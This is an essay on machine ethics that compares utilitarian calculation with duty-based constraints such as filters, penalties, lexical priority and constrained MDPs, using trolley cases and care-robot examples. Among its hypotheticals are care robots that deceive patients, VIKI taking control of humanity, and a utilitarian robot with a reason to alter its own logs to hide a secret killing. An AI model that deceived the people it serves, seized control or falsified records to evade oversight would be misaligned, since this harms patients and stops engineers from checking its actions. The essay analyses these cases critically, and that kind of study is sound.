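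The example is still difficult when we count everyone. Suppose 30 people are waiting, each takes one minute to serve, and the woman goes straight to the front. She saves 30 minutes and each of the others loses one, so the total waiting time stays the same. If her time really is worth more, jumping the queue gives the better total unless we also count the others' annoyance and the slight damage to the custom of queueing. Kuipers describes the same kind of damage when he warns that selfish robots will erode trust.

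The harm from the care robot's lie can be calculated in a similar way. Suppose that if the man finds out, the news reaches 1,000 other patients and each loses a little confidence in care robots. The expected loss is the 0.2 probability that he finds out, times 1,000 patients, times the loss to each. These numbers are again invented.

| Loss to each other patient if he finds out | Expected loss to all of them | Score for the lie | Score for the truth |
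|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.015 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.02 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

The right action depends on whether each patient loses more or less than 0.015 units of confidence. Nobody has measured this loss, and an ordinary survey couldn't detect one that small. If patients' confidence typically varied by about 2 units between people, a researcher comparing two separate groups would need roughly 280,000 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.015-unit difference, far more than the 1,000 people in the example.

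We can estimate the harm from lost confidence by asking what patients would do differently. A walk is worth 10 units, so a loss of 0.015 units to each of 1,000 patients, or 15 units in total, equals one and a half walks. If lost confidence matters only because patients refuse walks, telling the truth is better once discovery of the lie leads the other patients to miss two walks in total. That doesn't seem unlikely among 1,000 people who have just heard that their robots may be lying to them. The robot could record missed walks, but it would be hard to tell which ones the lie had caused.

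A loss of 0.015 units may do harm even if nobody can feel it, though a hedonist might object that an unfelt loss can't make anyone less happy. A hundred such losses add up to 1.5 units, which patients might well notice, and it would be odd if none of the lies that caused those losses had done any harm. A missed walk also damages a patient's health whether or not he noticed his confidence slipping.

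Patients' confidence may not fall by the same amount each time they discover a lie. For example, newspapers might ignore the first 99 lies that patients discover and report the hundredth, at which point every patient loses 1.5 units. If the robot knew that patients had discovered only 40 lies so far, it could expect one more discovery to do no harm to the other patients. If it had no idea how many they had discovered, it might give its own lie a 1-in-100 chance of being the one reported. The expected loss to each patient is then 0.01 × 1.5 = 0.015, the same as if each of the 100 discoveries did equal damage.

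Robots that share software will all make the same decision in the same situation. If each of 1,000 robots estimates that one discovered lie lowers each patient's confidence by 0.01 units, each will lie to its own patient, and about 200 patients will find out in a single morning. If the estimate holds for every discovery, each patient loses about 2 units of confidence and lying is still the better policy. But 200 discoveries at once might cause a scandal, and if each patient lost more than 3 units, all the robots should have told the truth. A survey of a few dozen patients could detect a drop that large, but only after the robots had told 1,000 lies.

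## When does the action with the highest utility violate a duty or a right?

A robot that maximises total utility may do something most people consider forbidden, even if all its estimates are correct. Maximising utility sometimes requires lying, breaking a promise or killing somebody. Philosophers mostly study these conflicts through invented cases in which the facts are given, so that people can disagree only about the morality.

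### The switch, the footbridge and the surgeon

The best-known cases appear in *The Trolley Problem* (Thomson, 1985), which builds on an example by the philosopher Philippa Foot. A runaway trolley is about to kill five workmen. A bystander can throw a switch to send it onto a side track, where it will kill one man instead. In another case there is no switch, but somebody could stop the trolley by pushing a heavy man off a footbridge into its path. In the last case, a surgeon has five patients who will die today without new organs. A healthy young man with the right blood type comes in for a check-up, but he refuses when the surgeon asks for his organs.

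In all three cases, killing one person saves five. An act-utilitarian robot that considered only the number of lives would throw the switch to turn the trolley onto one person, push a man into the trolley's path, and cut up a patient for his organs. Thomson thought it was permissible for the bystander to throw the switch, but everybody she asked rejected the push and the operation.

Foot's explanation is that killing is worse than letting die. The surgeon who operates kills one person, while the surgeon who refuses only lets five die. Thomson objects that the bystander also chooses between killing one and letting five die, and may still throw the switch.

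Perhaps the surgeon's mistake is to use the young man as a means. One test is whether the agent could still save the five if the one person weren't there. The bystander could, but the surgeon needs the young man. Now suppose the side track loops back towards the five, so that the trolley will reach them unless the one man's body stops it. The bystander then needs him too, and Thomson doubts that an extra bit of track can make so much difference. A robot with a strict rule against using people as means would throw the switch on the original track but refuse on the loop.

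Thomson's own explanation relies on Ronald Dworkin's idea that rights "trump" utilities, so higher total utility isn't enough to justify infringing somebody's right. The bystander has a further justification, because he redirects a danger that would kill people anyway, by means that don't themselves infringe anybody's rights. But pushing a man off a bridge infringes his rights even if he lands unhurt.

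| Case | Does the agent redirect an existing danger? | Do the means themselves infringe a right? | Thomson's verdict in 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | Yes | No | Permissible |
| Footbridge | Yes | Yes | Wrong |
| Surgeon | No | Yes | Wrong |

A robot in charge of a hospital's ventilation could face the same distinction. In one of Thomson's cases, lethal fumes from the building next door are drifting towards a room with five patients, and she thinks we may deflect them into a room with one. In another, a ceiling is about to fall on the five, and the only machine that can hold it up will release lethal fumes into the room with one patient. She thinks we must not switch it on. A robot that only counted deaths would treat the two cases alike, because both are a choice between one death and five.

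Thomson admitted that it wasn't clear to her why redirecting a danger should have this special status, and in 2008 she changed her mind about the switch. Shaver (2011) sets out her new argument in *Thomson’s Trolley Switch*. In her argument, the bystander could also turn the trolley onto himself. Morality doesn't require this of him, but if he isn't willing to sacrifice himself, he can't decently sacrifice somebody else. A bystander who would have sacrificed himself may not throw the switch either, because the workman hasn't consented and doing nothing is permissible.

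Shaver replies that a person with a flawed character can still do the right thing. Somebody who wouldn't accept a blackened toenail to save five people should still blacken another person's toenail if nothing else will save the five. As for consent, five deaths are also a serious objection to doing nothing.

The part about self-sacrifice hardly applies to robots. *Feats without Heroes* (2016) points out that a robot may have no relationships and no stake in its own destruction. If a child runs in front of a car, a road-repair robot could pull off one of its limbs and use it to save her. For such a robot, only the weaker argument, the one from consent, remains. Thomson's change of mind also gives utilitarians some reason to distrust firm judgements about trolleys, though she still thought it wrong to push the man.

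### VIKI and the separateness of persons

Grau (2010), in *There is no 'I' in 'Robot'*, discusses VIKI, the utilitarian central intelligence in the 2004 film *I, Robot*. VIKI has to obey Asimov's law against harming humans, but reads it as protecting humanity as a whole. It predicts that humans will destroy themselves, so it has its robots take control. "Some humans must be sacrificed," it says, and "some freedoms must be surrendered". Grau observes that nothing in the film suggests VIKI has miscalculated, and that its robots try to avoid killing anyone.

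People whom the robots only restrain may be better off for it. Their complaint is about paternalism, because VIKI has overruled them about their own lives. Grau thinks paternalism offends us largely because paternalistic people often don't have our best interests at heart. In the film, VIKI is trying to serve people's interests, but nobody could be certain that a real robot was.

People whom the robots seriously hurt have a different complaint, because the benefit goes to others. A person can sensibly accept a painful treatment now for better health later because he gets the benefit himself, but the young man in the surgeon's clinic gets nothing from the five transplants. Grau cites the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that utilitarianism extends reasoning about one person's trade-offs to a whole society as if it were a single person, and so "does not take seriously the distinction between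 persons".

A utilitarian can answer that each of the five patients is also a separate person with a life to lose, and that refusing to operate doesn't respect their separateness any better. This is a fair point about the numbers, but it doesn't explain why the young man's refusal should count only through its effect on total utility.

Grau's version of the surgeon case also raises a problem about justice. The victim is lonely and unhappy, so his death would reduce total utility less, which strengthens the utilitarian case for the operation. But it seems unjust that his misery should make him the best person to kill.

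Adding rights to the utility function wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose a designer subtracts a large number for every killing. In one of Thomson's variants, the surgeon's five patients are ill because he poisoned them. If he lets them die, he will have killed five people, and if he operates, he will have killed only one, so the operation still has the higher utility. Thomson thinks he must not operate. A deontological constraint forbids the surgeon to kill this man, even when killing him would mean fewer killings overall.

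Promises produce milder conflicts. Suppose the care robot promises its patient not to tell his daughter about a minor fall. The next day, telling her would do 4 units of good and keeping quiet would do 3, counting the damage to trust. An act utilitarian would want the robot to tell her. Ross would have said that preventing a serious injury could justify breaking the promise, but that one extra unit of good could not.

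### A robot that leaves a dying patient

*Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* (Baum, Hermanns and Speith, 2019) describes a hospital robot that serves up to three patients in separate rooms. When a patient calls, the robot knows only how likely each kind of task is, from fetching water to resuscitation. If patients could say how urgent their requests were, they might be tempted to call everything urgent. One day the robot is with a patient who needs resuscitation. It has enough power to resuscitate the patient, but not enough to return to its charging station afterwards.

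Suppose reanimation works half the time, the other two patients will certainly need it later, and nobody else can help. These numbers are invented. If the robot stays, it saves 0.5 lives on average. If it recharges, the patient in front of it dies and it saves 1 life on average, so it leaves.

Baum and colleagues think at least some ethicists would want the robot to stay, and that adjusting the utilities can't guarantee this. Enough later patients can outweigh any finite penalty for leaving. If the designer subtracts 0.6 lives' worth of utility for abandoning a patient, leaving scores 0.4 and the robot stays. In a larger hospital with ten later emergencies, leaving would score 5 − 0.6 = 4.4 and the robot would go.

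That is true, but with ten lives at stake it is much less obvious that the robot should stay. The robot doesn't kill the patient it leaves, and the later patients have as good a claim to its help as he does. The patients might even have agreed in advance to let the robot recharge. If all three are equally likely to collapse first, each has a one-in-three chance of surviving if the robot recharges and a one-in-six chance if it stays. Once one of them has collapsed, though, his chance is one in two if the robot stays and zero if it leaves, and Rawls's objection is that the higher average chance doesn't help him.

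Baum and colleagues also argue that people who saw the robot turn around and leave wouldn't trust it. This is an argument about consequences, so an act utilitarian can accept it and include the lost trust in the utility calculation. They concede that a full moral agent would do this, but reply that robots aren't such agents, that consequentialism isn't common sense, and that people want hard guarantees about what a robot will never do. The hospital case is therefore better evidence against trusting a robot's calculations than against act utilitarianism.

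### One thought too many

Del Spooner, the hero of *I, Robot*, hates robots because one rescued him from drowning and left a young girl to die. It had calculated a 45% chance of saving him and an 11% chance of saving her. Spooner thinks 11% was more than enough for the robot to try to save the girl.

Grau first asks whether the robot miscalculated, since the girl had more of her life ahead of her. For the calculation to favour her, saving her would have to be worth more than 45/11 (about 4.1) times as much as saving Del. If Del had 40 years left and the girl 75, the robot could expect to save 18 years by helping him and about 8 by helping her, so the difference in age isn't enough. Grau also mentions her probable capacity for joy and her grieving family, but he suspects that Del objects to the robot's calculating at all.

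The philosopher Bernard Williams made a similar objection to utilitarianism. In his example, a man can save either his wife or a stranger. If he has to reason that she is his wife *and* that it is permissible in such situations to save one's wife, he has had "one thought too many". Grau calls this the integrity objection, because Williams thought that demanding such impartiality undermines the commitments that make a person who he is. Grau points out that even if total utility is only a criterion of right action and the man needn't think about it, the theory would still justify his love by its effect on the total.

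Grau finds the objection powerful against human utilitarians but doubts that it applies to robots. A robot has no wife, and its makers largely decide whether it has any projects that could conflict with impartiality. Gips's "moral saints" would give up nothing if they had no self. Grau thinks it might be wrong to build a robot that needs a meaningful life and then make it set that life aside for the general good, which is a reason not to build in that need.

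*Feats without Heroes* gives the example of a severely depressed man who asks his domestic robot to sit with him all night because he is afraid of doing "something stupid", although missing its recharge will damage the battery. A human carer could reasonably refuse a request that would ruin her own health. The damage to the robot might matter only because it would reduce the good the robot could do before a replacement arrived.

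Even without the integrity objection, the objections on behalf of the people a robot affects remain, because the surgeon's patient is killed whether or not the killer has a self. Grau therefore concludes that robots shouldn't treat humans as a utilitarian would, however we design them. He would allow robots to treat each other this way if they can feel but have no individual identity, because he thinks such robots, like many animals, have no individual rights that a sacrifice could violate.

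Part of Williams's example may also apply to robots. The care robot doesn't love its patient, but he depends on it, and his family may have bought it to look after him. If it left him to help two strangers, it wouldn't break any commitment of its own, but he could still complain that it had abandoned him. His complaint would be based on the robot's role and its makers' promises, so it belongs with the objection about promises.

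### What if nobody finds out?

A utilitarian can accept that the surgeon should operate, or deny that operating produces the best total, as Kuipers does. In his version, the healthy man has come in for a colonoscopy. If people learned that doctors sacrificed such patients for the greater good, fewer would have colonoscopies, and more would die of undetected cancer. The operation saves a net four lives, so five extra deaths would be enough to make it wrong.

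Kuipers also asks how anyone could know that the heavy man's body would stop the trolley. Pushing him can have the higher expected utility even if it will probably fail. A push that works with probability *q* saves 5*q* lives on average and kills one person, so the expected number of lives saved exceeds the one lost whenever *q* is above 0.2.

The argument about colonoscopies works only if people find out. Suppose exposure would lead to 1,000 deaths. A surgeon who put the probability of exposure below 0.4% should then operate, because the expected loss would be less than the four lives gained. He would also have a good reason to falsify the records. Sidgwick accepted that an action that would be wrong if done openly can occasionally be right if done in secret. But few people think a patient's right not to be killed depends on whether the killing would be discovered.

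Secrets may be harder for a robot to keep, since engineers can inspect its programs and logs. This strengthens Kuipers's argument in practice, provided the robot can't alter its own logs. An act-utilitarian robot would have a reason to alter them if it expected exposure to do harm.

### Does a robot need a concept of duty?

Another reply is that duties and rights shouldn't appear in a robot's reasoning at all. Smakman argues in *Robots and moral obligations* (2016) that there is no ultimate reason to program robots with concepts such as *obligation* or *morally wrong*. Humans should keep these concepts to assess people, take a stand, and motivate good behaviour. Smakman thinks robots are completely rational and don't need the extra motivation, so a concept of what promotes well-being is enough for them.

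The argument draws on Crisp's *Reasons and the Good* (2006), which holds that our ultimate reasons for action don't depend on moral concepts. On this view, the ultimate reason not to kill the young man is the effect his death would have on his well-being and other people's, and calling the killing "wrong" adds no further reason. Crisp isn't a pure utilitarian, because he lets people give some priority to their own good. A robot with no good of its own would have nothing to prioritise, which may be why the view looks so utilitarian when Smakman applies it to machines.

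Crisp's claim does not fully support Smakman's conclusion. Hooker (2022) explains that everyday ethical thought might work far better with moral concepts, even if philosophers can do without them when they look for ultimate principles. Crisp sees no conflict between avoiding these concepts in philosophy and making the strongest moral condemnations outside it. A robot's decision about whether to lie to a patient is much closer to everyday ethical thought than to the search for ultimate principles.

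Rules about duty protect people from bad estimates, even if Smakman is probably right that a robot doesn't need guilt or praise to keep it honest. A robot with little time and a poor model of its patient is not completely rational in the relevant sense, and Smakman admits that how a robot would know which action promotes well-being most is still debated. The robot would also need to understand duties as facts about people, or it couldn't predict how the patient would react to a broken promise.

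None of this settles the surgeon case. If only well-being counts and the secret will not come out, the robot should operate. Somebody who thinks the young man's refusal is a reason in itself not to operate will take that conclusion as evidence that Crisp's list of ultimate reasons is incomplete.

### A thousand robots with one program

A robot that shares its program with 999 others can't easily treat a decision as an exception, as a human surgeon can, because all the robots make decisions the same way. Each choice is in effect a policy, which is hard to keep secret.

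In the invented example of the refused walk, lying to the patient scores 6 and telling the truth scores 3, assuming that patients generally believe the robot. Once patients know that care robots lie, the robot has only a 0.2 probability of persuading them, whether it lies or tells the truth. The walk is then worth 0.2 × 10 = 2 units on average, and the annoyance still subtracts 1. Discovering a lie subtracts nothing further, because patients already expect it, so lying and telling the truth each score 1.

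| Policy for all the robots | Units per patient each morning |
|---|---|
| Tell the truth, and patients believe it | 3 |
| Lie, and nobody knows about the practice | 6 |
| Lie, and everybody knows about the practice | 1 |

Suppose all the robots lie on the first morning, and everybody hears about the 200 or so discoveries by the next day. Over 100 mornings, each patient then gets 6 + 99 × 1 = 105 units from the lying robots, compared with 300 from honest ones. Lying would be the better policy only if it stayed hidden for more than 40 of the 100 mornings.

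This argument works when one decision determines what all the robots do, and act utilitarianism then doesn't recommend the lie. The designer who writes the robots' software makes such a decision. Her choice affects every patient, and the version that makes the robots honest has the best consequences, so she can conclude from act utilitarianism, without rule utilitarianism, that she should install it.

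A single robot's position is less clear. Its lie doesn't cause the other 999 robots to lie, but they will lie too because they run the same program. Decision theorists disagree about whether an agent should consider choices that match its own but it doesn't cause. If it should, the robot has an act-utilitarian reason to be honest.

Suppose one robot runs a program that no other robot shares, and patients elsewhere will never hear about it. Lying still scores 6 and telling the truth scores 3, so act utilitarianism recommends the lie. Someone who says the lie is wrong because of what would happen if every robot lied is applying rule utilitarianism instead.

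The policy argument doesn't produce a strict duty of honesty, even for the whole fleet. The designer could have each robot lie on one randomly chosen morning in 100. About two patients a day would find out, and if the public still trusted the robots, the average would rise from 3 to 3.03 units. The policy with the highest utility would have the robots lie as often as they could without losing the public's trust.

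The argument is a stronger reason to spare the surgeon's patient, since 1,000 surgical robots could hardly harvest organs in secret. It is no reason to leave the people in *I, Robot* free, because VIKI's robots already act on a single decision and do so openly. If the film is right about what would happen otherwise, taking control is the policy with the highest total utility.

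## How can a robot combine utility with duties it may not break?

Suppose the care robot's designer wants it to do as much good as it can without deceiving its patient. On the morning of the refused walk, lying scores 6, asking truthfully scores 3 and doing nothing scores 0. The designer can build in this duty as a filter, a penalty, a lexical priority or a limit on expected violations. Any of these can make the robot ask truthfully that morning, but they give different results when the stakes rise or when the robot isn't sure whether an action will break the duty.

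### Four designs

A *filter* removes the forbidden actions and maximises expected utility over the rest:

choose a from A \ F so that EU(a) is as high as possible

Here A is the set of available actions and F is the set of forbidden ones. If F contains deception, the robot rules out the lie before comparing scores. It then chooses between the remaining actions, which score 3 and 0, and asks truthfully.

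A *penalty* leaves the lie on the list but subtracts a finite cost for each violation:

score(a) = EU(a) − λ × v(a)

where v(a) is the expected number of violations and λ is the cost of each. The lie now scores 6 − λ, so the robot tells the truth only if λ is more than 3. Now suppose the walk is part of a treatment worth 100 units instead of 10. The lie scores 0.9 × 100 − 1 − 2 = 87 before the penalty and the truth scores 0.4 × 100 − 1 = 39, so λ has to be more than 48. If the walk is worth W units, the lie is ahead by 0.5W − 2. A designer who settled on a penalty of 10 with ordinary mornings in mind has built a robot that will start lying once a walk is worth more than 24.

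*Lexical priority* is an ordering in which a lower consideration counts only when the higher ones are tied. With one duty, the robot prefers action a to action b if

v(a) < v(b), or v(a) = v(b) and EU(a) > EU(b)

Asking truthfully and doing nothing both avoid lying, so the robot chooses between them by utility and asks truthfully. If it has several duties, it compares violations of the most important one first, then the next, and so on. *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and two co-authors, 2016) uses an order of this kind. According to *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020), a policy ranks all the ethical principles, and the program selects plans by that ranking. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel add in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (2019) that the program compares plans by their worst violations. It would therefore choose a plan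 with fifty slightly lesser violations over a plan with one grave violation.

The last design is a *constrained Markov decision process*. It gives each state and action a cost C as well as a reward R, and looks for the policy that will

maximise E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ C(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d

If C is 1 whenever the robot lies and 0 otherwise, and γ is 1, then d is the number of lies the robot may tell on average during its stay. In the earlier ten-day example, the patient never walks at the robot's request again once he catches it lying. The best policies are:

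| Limit d | Best policy | Expected total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ask truthfully every day | 30 |
| 0.1 | Ask truthfully for nine days, then lie with probability 0.1 | 30.3 |
| 1 | Ask truthfully for nine days, then lie | 33 |
| 3 | Ask truthfully for six days, then lie until caught | 35.7 |

The limit, unlike a fixed penalty, still holds if the walks become ten times as valuable. But any limit above 0 permits some lies. If d is 0.1, a fleet of 1,000 robots would tell about 100 lies every ten days.

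A designer can also constrain the kinds of behaviour a policy may include. Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, express the constraint in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. Their method improves a policy step by step while keeping to the constraint, and they show that it reaches a local maximum, where nearby policies are no better but a very different one might be. They call the logic "Expected Act Utilitarianism", but their robot is not an act utilitarian, because it maximises the success of its mission, such as getting quickly from A to B.

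### Arkin's ethical governor

The roboticist Ronald Arkin and his colleagues designed a filter called the *ethical governor* for armed military robots, and built a prototype in a simulator. The governor sits between the software that proposes an action and the hardware that carries it out. When the software proposes using lethal force, the governor checks a list of prohibitions from the laws of war, such as the ban on attacking cultural landmarks. It then checks whether the rules for the mission require lethal force. If the action fails either check, the robot holds its fire. Otherwise, the governor looks for a weapon and firing position that will keep collateral damage low.

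The governor always has a permitted action available because it never forbids holding fire. That is convenient for an armed robot, but a care robot can do harm by failing to act. Arkin told Robohub that he wanted the architecture to work for other kinds of robots too. His laboratory had already developed an "intervening" version for health care, which helps manage the relationship between a patient and a caregiver.

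### HERA and the lie to Mr Smith

HERA, short for "hybrid ethical reasoning agents", is a software library that applies several ethical principles to the same choice. Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel argue in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* that an action is likely to be acceptable to more people if several principles permit it. If the principles conflict, the robot can hesitate and ask a human.

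One of their examples closely resembles the lie in *Robot & Frank*. A care robot tells the elderly Mr Smith that it will end up in the junkyard if it can't motivate him, and he starts doing his daily exercises. His false belief has a utility of −1, being healthy has +5 and being unhealthy has −5. Lying therefore has a total utility of 4 and not lying has −5, so the utilitarian principle permits only the lie.

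The *principle of double effect* forbids the lie. It allows bad effects as side effects but not as the means to a good one, and here the false belief is what makes Mr Smith exercise. HERA also has a Pareto principle, which rules out an option only if another is at least as good in every respect and better in some. It permits both lying and refraining, because lying is better for Mr Smith's health and refraining is better for the truth of his beliefs.

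Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel extend this approach from single actions to plans, which are sequences of actions a₀, …, aₙ₋₁ ending in a state sₙ. The function u gives separate moral values to actions and to facts about the world, and the value of a state is the sum of the values of its facts. Three of their definitions are:

- Under deontology, a plan is permissible if u(aᵢ) ≥ 0 for every action in it.
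- Under utilitarianism, a plan is permissible if u(sₙ) ≥ u(s′) for every state s′ that the robot could have reached.
- Under do-no-harm, a plan is permissible if every bad fact in sₙ would still have been there whichever of the plan's actions the robot had skipped.

They also define an "Asimovian" principle, under which a plan is impermissible if it ends with any harm that some other plan would have prevented. Applied to the trolley cases, the definitions give these verdicts:

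| Option | Deontology | Utilitarianism | Do-no-harm | Asimovian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the switch | Permissible | Permissible | Impermissible | Impermissible |
| Push the man | Impermissible | Permissible | Impermissible | Impermissible |
| Do nothing | Permissible | Impermissible | Permissible | Impermissible |

Deontology permits pulling the lever and forbids pushing only because the modellers gave pulling the lever a value of 0 and pushing a value of −1. Whether it permits lying also depends on how the designer assigns values. She can attach the −1 to the act of lying, in which case the deontological definition forbids it, or to Mr Smith's false belief, in which case the act has a value of 0 and is permitted. Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel mention both options. The program applies the duty reliably, but the designer has to decide beforehand which actions are wrong.

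The do-no-harm definition is strict even about small harms. Asking the care robot's patient to walk annoys him, and he wouldn't have been annoyed if the robot had kept quiet. If annoyance counts as a bad fact, both the lie and the honest request are impermissible, so the robot must do nothing. The definition is lenient about temporary harms, however, because it applies only to the final state. If a robot lied in the morning and confessed in the evening, the false belief would be gone by the end of the plan. Lindner and colleagues suggest adding a fact that becomes true when harm occurs and stays true afterwards.

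Krarup, Lindner and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations*, turn these definitions into filters that run before planning starts. For deontology, the program deletes every action with a negative value and gives the planner the rest. With this filter, Frank's robot could not have planned the burglary if its designer had given theft a negative value.

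Krarup and colleagues' version of do-no-harm could lead to more deaths than the earlier one. In one of HERA's test cases, an overloaded boat will sink and drown four people unless the crew throws the biggest of them overboard. The earlier definition permits this because he would have died anyway. Under the newer definition, a plan causes a harm if the harm holds at the end and some action in the plan had it as an effect. If his death is modelled as an effect of throwing him overboard, the plan is impermissible and all four drown.

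### Kim, Hooker and Donaldson's tests

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, propose that a machine should derive the forbidden actions from general principles, so that its designer doesn't have to list them. They set out the logic of the scheme but did not build it. Each of the machine's rules is an *action plan* of the form "if reasons C apply, do A", and each plan must pass three tests.

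The *generalisation* test is a version of Kant's idea that we should act only on principles everyone could follow. The agent must be able to believe rationally that everyone with the same reasons could do the same thing and those reasons would still apply. Suppose somebody steals a watch because he wants it and can get away with it. If everyone in his position stole, shops would improve their security and he couldn't get away with it, so his plan fails the test. A plan to use an ambulance's siren on every trip also fails if other drivers would learn to ignore sirens. Applying the test therefore requires evidence about how people such as shop owners and drivers would respond.

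The *autonomy* test forbids plans that conflict with somebody else's ethical plan unless that person has given informed consent. Pulling a pedestrian out of the path of a car she hasn't noticed is coercion, but it passes the test because she plans to cross if no car is coming. Since a car is coming, her plan doesn't apply, and pulling her back doesn't conflict with it.

Utility comes last. An action A passes the utility test if the agent can rationally believe that, for every alternative A′,

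E(C, A′) → u(C, A) ≥ u(C, A′)

where E(C, A′) means that A′ is available and passes the other two tests, and u is the total expected utility for everyone affected. A forbidden action can therefore never beat a permitted one, however much good it would do.

A care robot might plan to tell a patient a false story if he refuses a useful walk and the story would get him to go. If every care robot did this, patients would stop believing such stories, and the stories would no longer get them to walk. The lie therefore fails the generalisation test. Of the remaining options, the robot chooses to ask truthfully because that has the higher utility, 3 rather than 0.

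The result depends on how the designer words the reasons. If the plan tells the robot to lie only on one randomly chosen morning in 100, patients might still believe it even if every robot did the same, and the lie would then pass the test. Kim and colleagues require the reasons to be the most general ones that the agent takes to justify the action. This rules out some convenient details, but the random schedule is relevant because it keeps the patients' trust. Powers warns in *Deontological Machine Ethics* (2005) that a consistency test of this kind may be vacuous, forbidding only principles that obviously contradict themselves.

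The autonomy test might not rule out the lie either. Kim and colleagues imagine a driver who must brake for a pedestrian although another car is close behind. They say braking respects the second driver's autonomy because it might not cause a crash, even if a crash is likely. By the same reasoning, the lie is compatible with the patient's plan to stay at home, because one time in ten he stays at home anyway.

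Their exception for unethical plans weakens his protection further. A plan that fails the utility test doesn't count as ethical, so an agent may interfere with it. If the patient admits that the walk would do more good than harm but can't be bothered to go, his plan to stay at home seems to fail that test. Taken literally, the autonomy principle would then not protect him from being dragged outside.

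### When every action breaks a duty

Scheutz's objection that a robot may face a situation in which every option is forbidden applies most directly to filters. If A \ F is empty, the robot has nothing to choose from. The Asimovian principle produces this result in both trolley cases because it forbids inaction as well as action. A list that only prohibits actions, like the governor's, avoids the problem, but then the robot can never have a duty to help.

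Suppose the care robot has promised its patient not to tell his daughter about a fall, and she asks whether he has fallen. The robot would break its promise by saying yes and deceive her by saying no. It could decline to answer, unless it also has a duty to answer relatives' questions about his health. If each broken duty subtracts a penalty from an answer's utility, the robot would choose the answer with the highest total. If duties have lexical priority, it would keep the promise if promises ranked above honesty, and break it if they ranked below.

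One way to prevent such conflicts is to write exceptions into each duty, such as "keep promises unless a relative needs the information to prevent serious harm". Bench-Capon (2019) argues in *Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems* that nobody can foresee every exception, just as nobody can foresee every consequence of an action. Legislators deal with this by using vague terms such as "reasonable cause" and leaving courts to interpret them, but a robot has to interpret them itself before it acts.

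Another option is to treat the duties as *prima facie*, as Ross did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) warns that if good consequences can override such a duty, the theory risks collapsing into consequentialism. If only other duties can override it, we again have to write exceptions.

### Tiny risks

If deception carries an infinite penalty, the earlier 1-in-10,000 risk of accidentally misleading the patient makes an honest request as bad as a lie. Lexical priority ranks the request above the lie, because the request involves 0.0001 expected deceptions and the lie involves 1. But doing nothing involves no expected deceptions, so the robot will never speak to him again. Its utility calculation would matter only if two actions carried exactly the same risk, which rarely happens outside invented examples.

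The usual remedy is to ignore small enough risks. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) proposes a "shield" that filters out actions likely to violate a moral constraint. A sequence of actions is permissible if the agent remains "sufficiently unlikely" to violate the constraint along the way. With a cut-off of 1 in 1,000, the honest request passes and the lie fails. But over 100 mornings, the chance of at least one accidental deception is about 1%, so 100 requests that each pass would fail if the robot judged them together. The designer must therefore choose both the cut-off and the period over which the robot measures the risk.

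It might seem simpler to have the robot ignore small *differences* in risk, but this can make its preferences go round in a circle. Suppose differences below 0.001 count as ties, and the robot can ask the patient in three ways:

| Way of asking | Risk of misleading him | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | 0 | 1 |
| Friendly | 0.0006 | 2 |
| Joking | 0.0012 | 3 |

The robot prefers being friendly to being formal, and joking to being friendly, because each change raises utility and adds too little risk to count. But it prefers being formal to joking, because the combined increase in risk is large enough to count. Whichever option it chooses, it prefers another. Judging each action against a fixed risk cut-off avoids this circle.

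### Not lying versus minimising lies

Avoiding violations yourself is different from minimising their total number, as the case of the surgeon who poisoned his patients showed. Nozick described a "utilitarianism of rights", which aims to minimise violations because it treats respect for rights as part of the good to be maximised. Hurley (2013), in *Paradox of Deontology*, describes the opposite intuition. It seems wrong for one person to violate someone's rights even if that is the only way to stop two other people from violating somebody else's.

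The same problem can arise within one robot's future. Suppose a faulty update will make the care robot lie twice tomorrow. A technician can prevent this only if the patient phones him today, and the patient will phone only if the robot lies to him. A filter that checks each action separately forbids today's lie, so the robot lies twice tomorrow. With a penalty of λ per lie, the total penalty is λ if the robot lies today and 2λ if it doesn't, so it lies today if nothing else is at stake. A robot that gives the duty lexical priority also lies today if it counts future violations. In a constrained Markov decision process with a limit of one lie, lying today is the only policy that stays within the limit.

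The word "constraint" can therefore be misleading. A deontological constraint forbids each individual lie, while the constraint in a constrained Markov decision process is closer to a budget for lies. To impose a deontological constraint, a designer has to apply it to each action separately, counting only the lie the robot would tell by taking that action.

It is hard to explain why the philosopher's kind is better, though. If violations are bad, two seem worse than one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this problem "a huge thorn in the deontologist's side". A deontologist can reply that wrongs to different people don't add up, because nobody suffers the total. But the encyclopedia notes that harms wouldn't add up then either, so there would be no reason to turn the trolley away from the five.

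### Threshold deontology

Suppose the patient's house is on fire and he refuses to leave. A lie would get him out with probability 0.9 and the truth with probability 0.4. A strict filter would still make the robot tell the truth, although this makes the patient six times as likely to die. Some deontologists, following Kant, would accept this. Others are *threshold deontologists*, who think a duty holds until the consequences of keeping it become bad enough, after which the right act depends on the consequences.

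One way to program this is to let the robot lie only if the lie's expected utility exceeds that of the best honest option by more than a threshold T. With T at 48, the robot tells the truth on an ordinary morning and also, just barely, when the treatment is worth 100. If the patient's life is worth 10,000 units, the lie's expected utility in the fire is higher by about 5,000, so the robot lies. A robot with a penalty of 48 would do exactly the same. For a threshold deontologist, the fact that a penalty no longer prevents lying when the stakes are high enough is a reason to use one, provided λ is high enough, even though it looked like a defect earlier.

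Philosophers also distinguish a fixed threshold from a sliding one, which is higher for more serious wrongs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts stepping on a snail with stepping on a baby. A designer could implement a sliding threshold by giving each duty its own λ.

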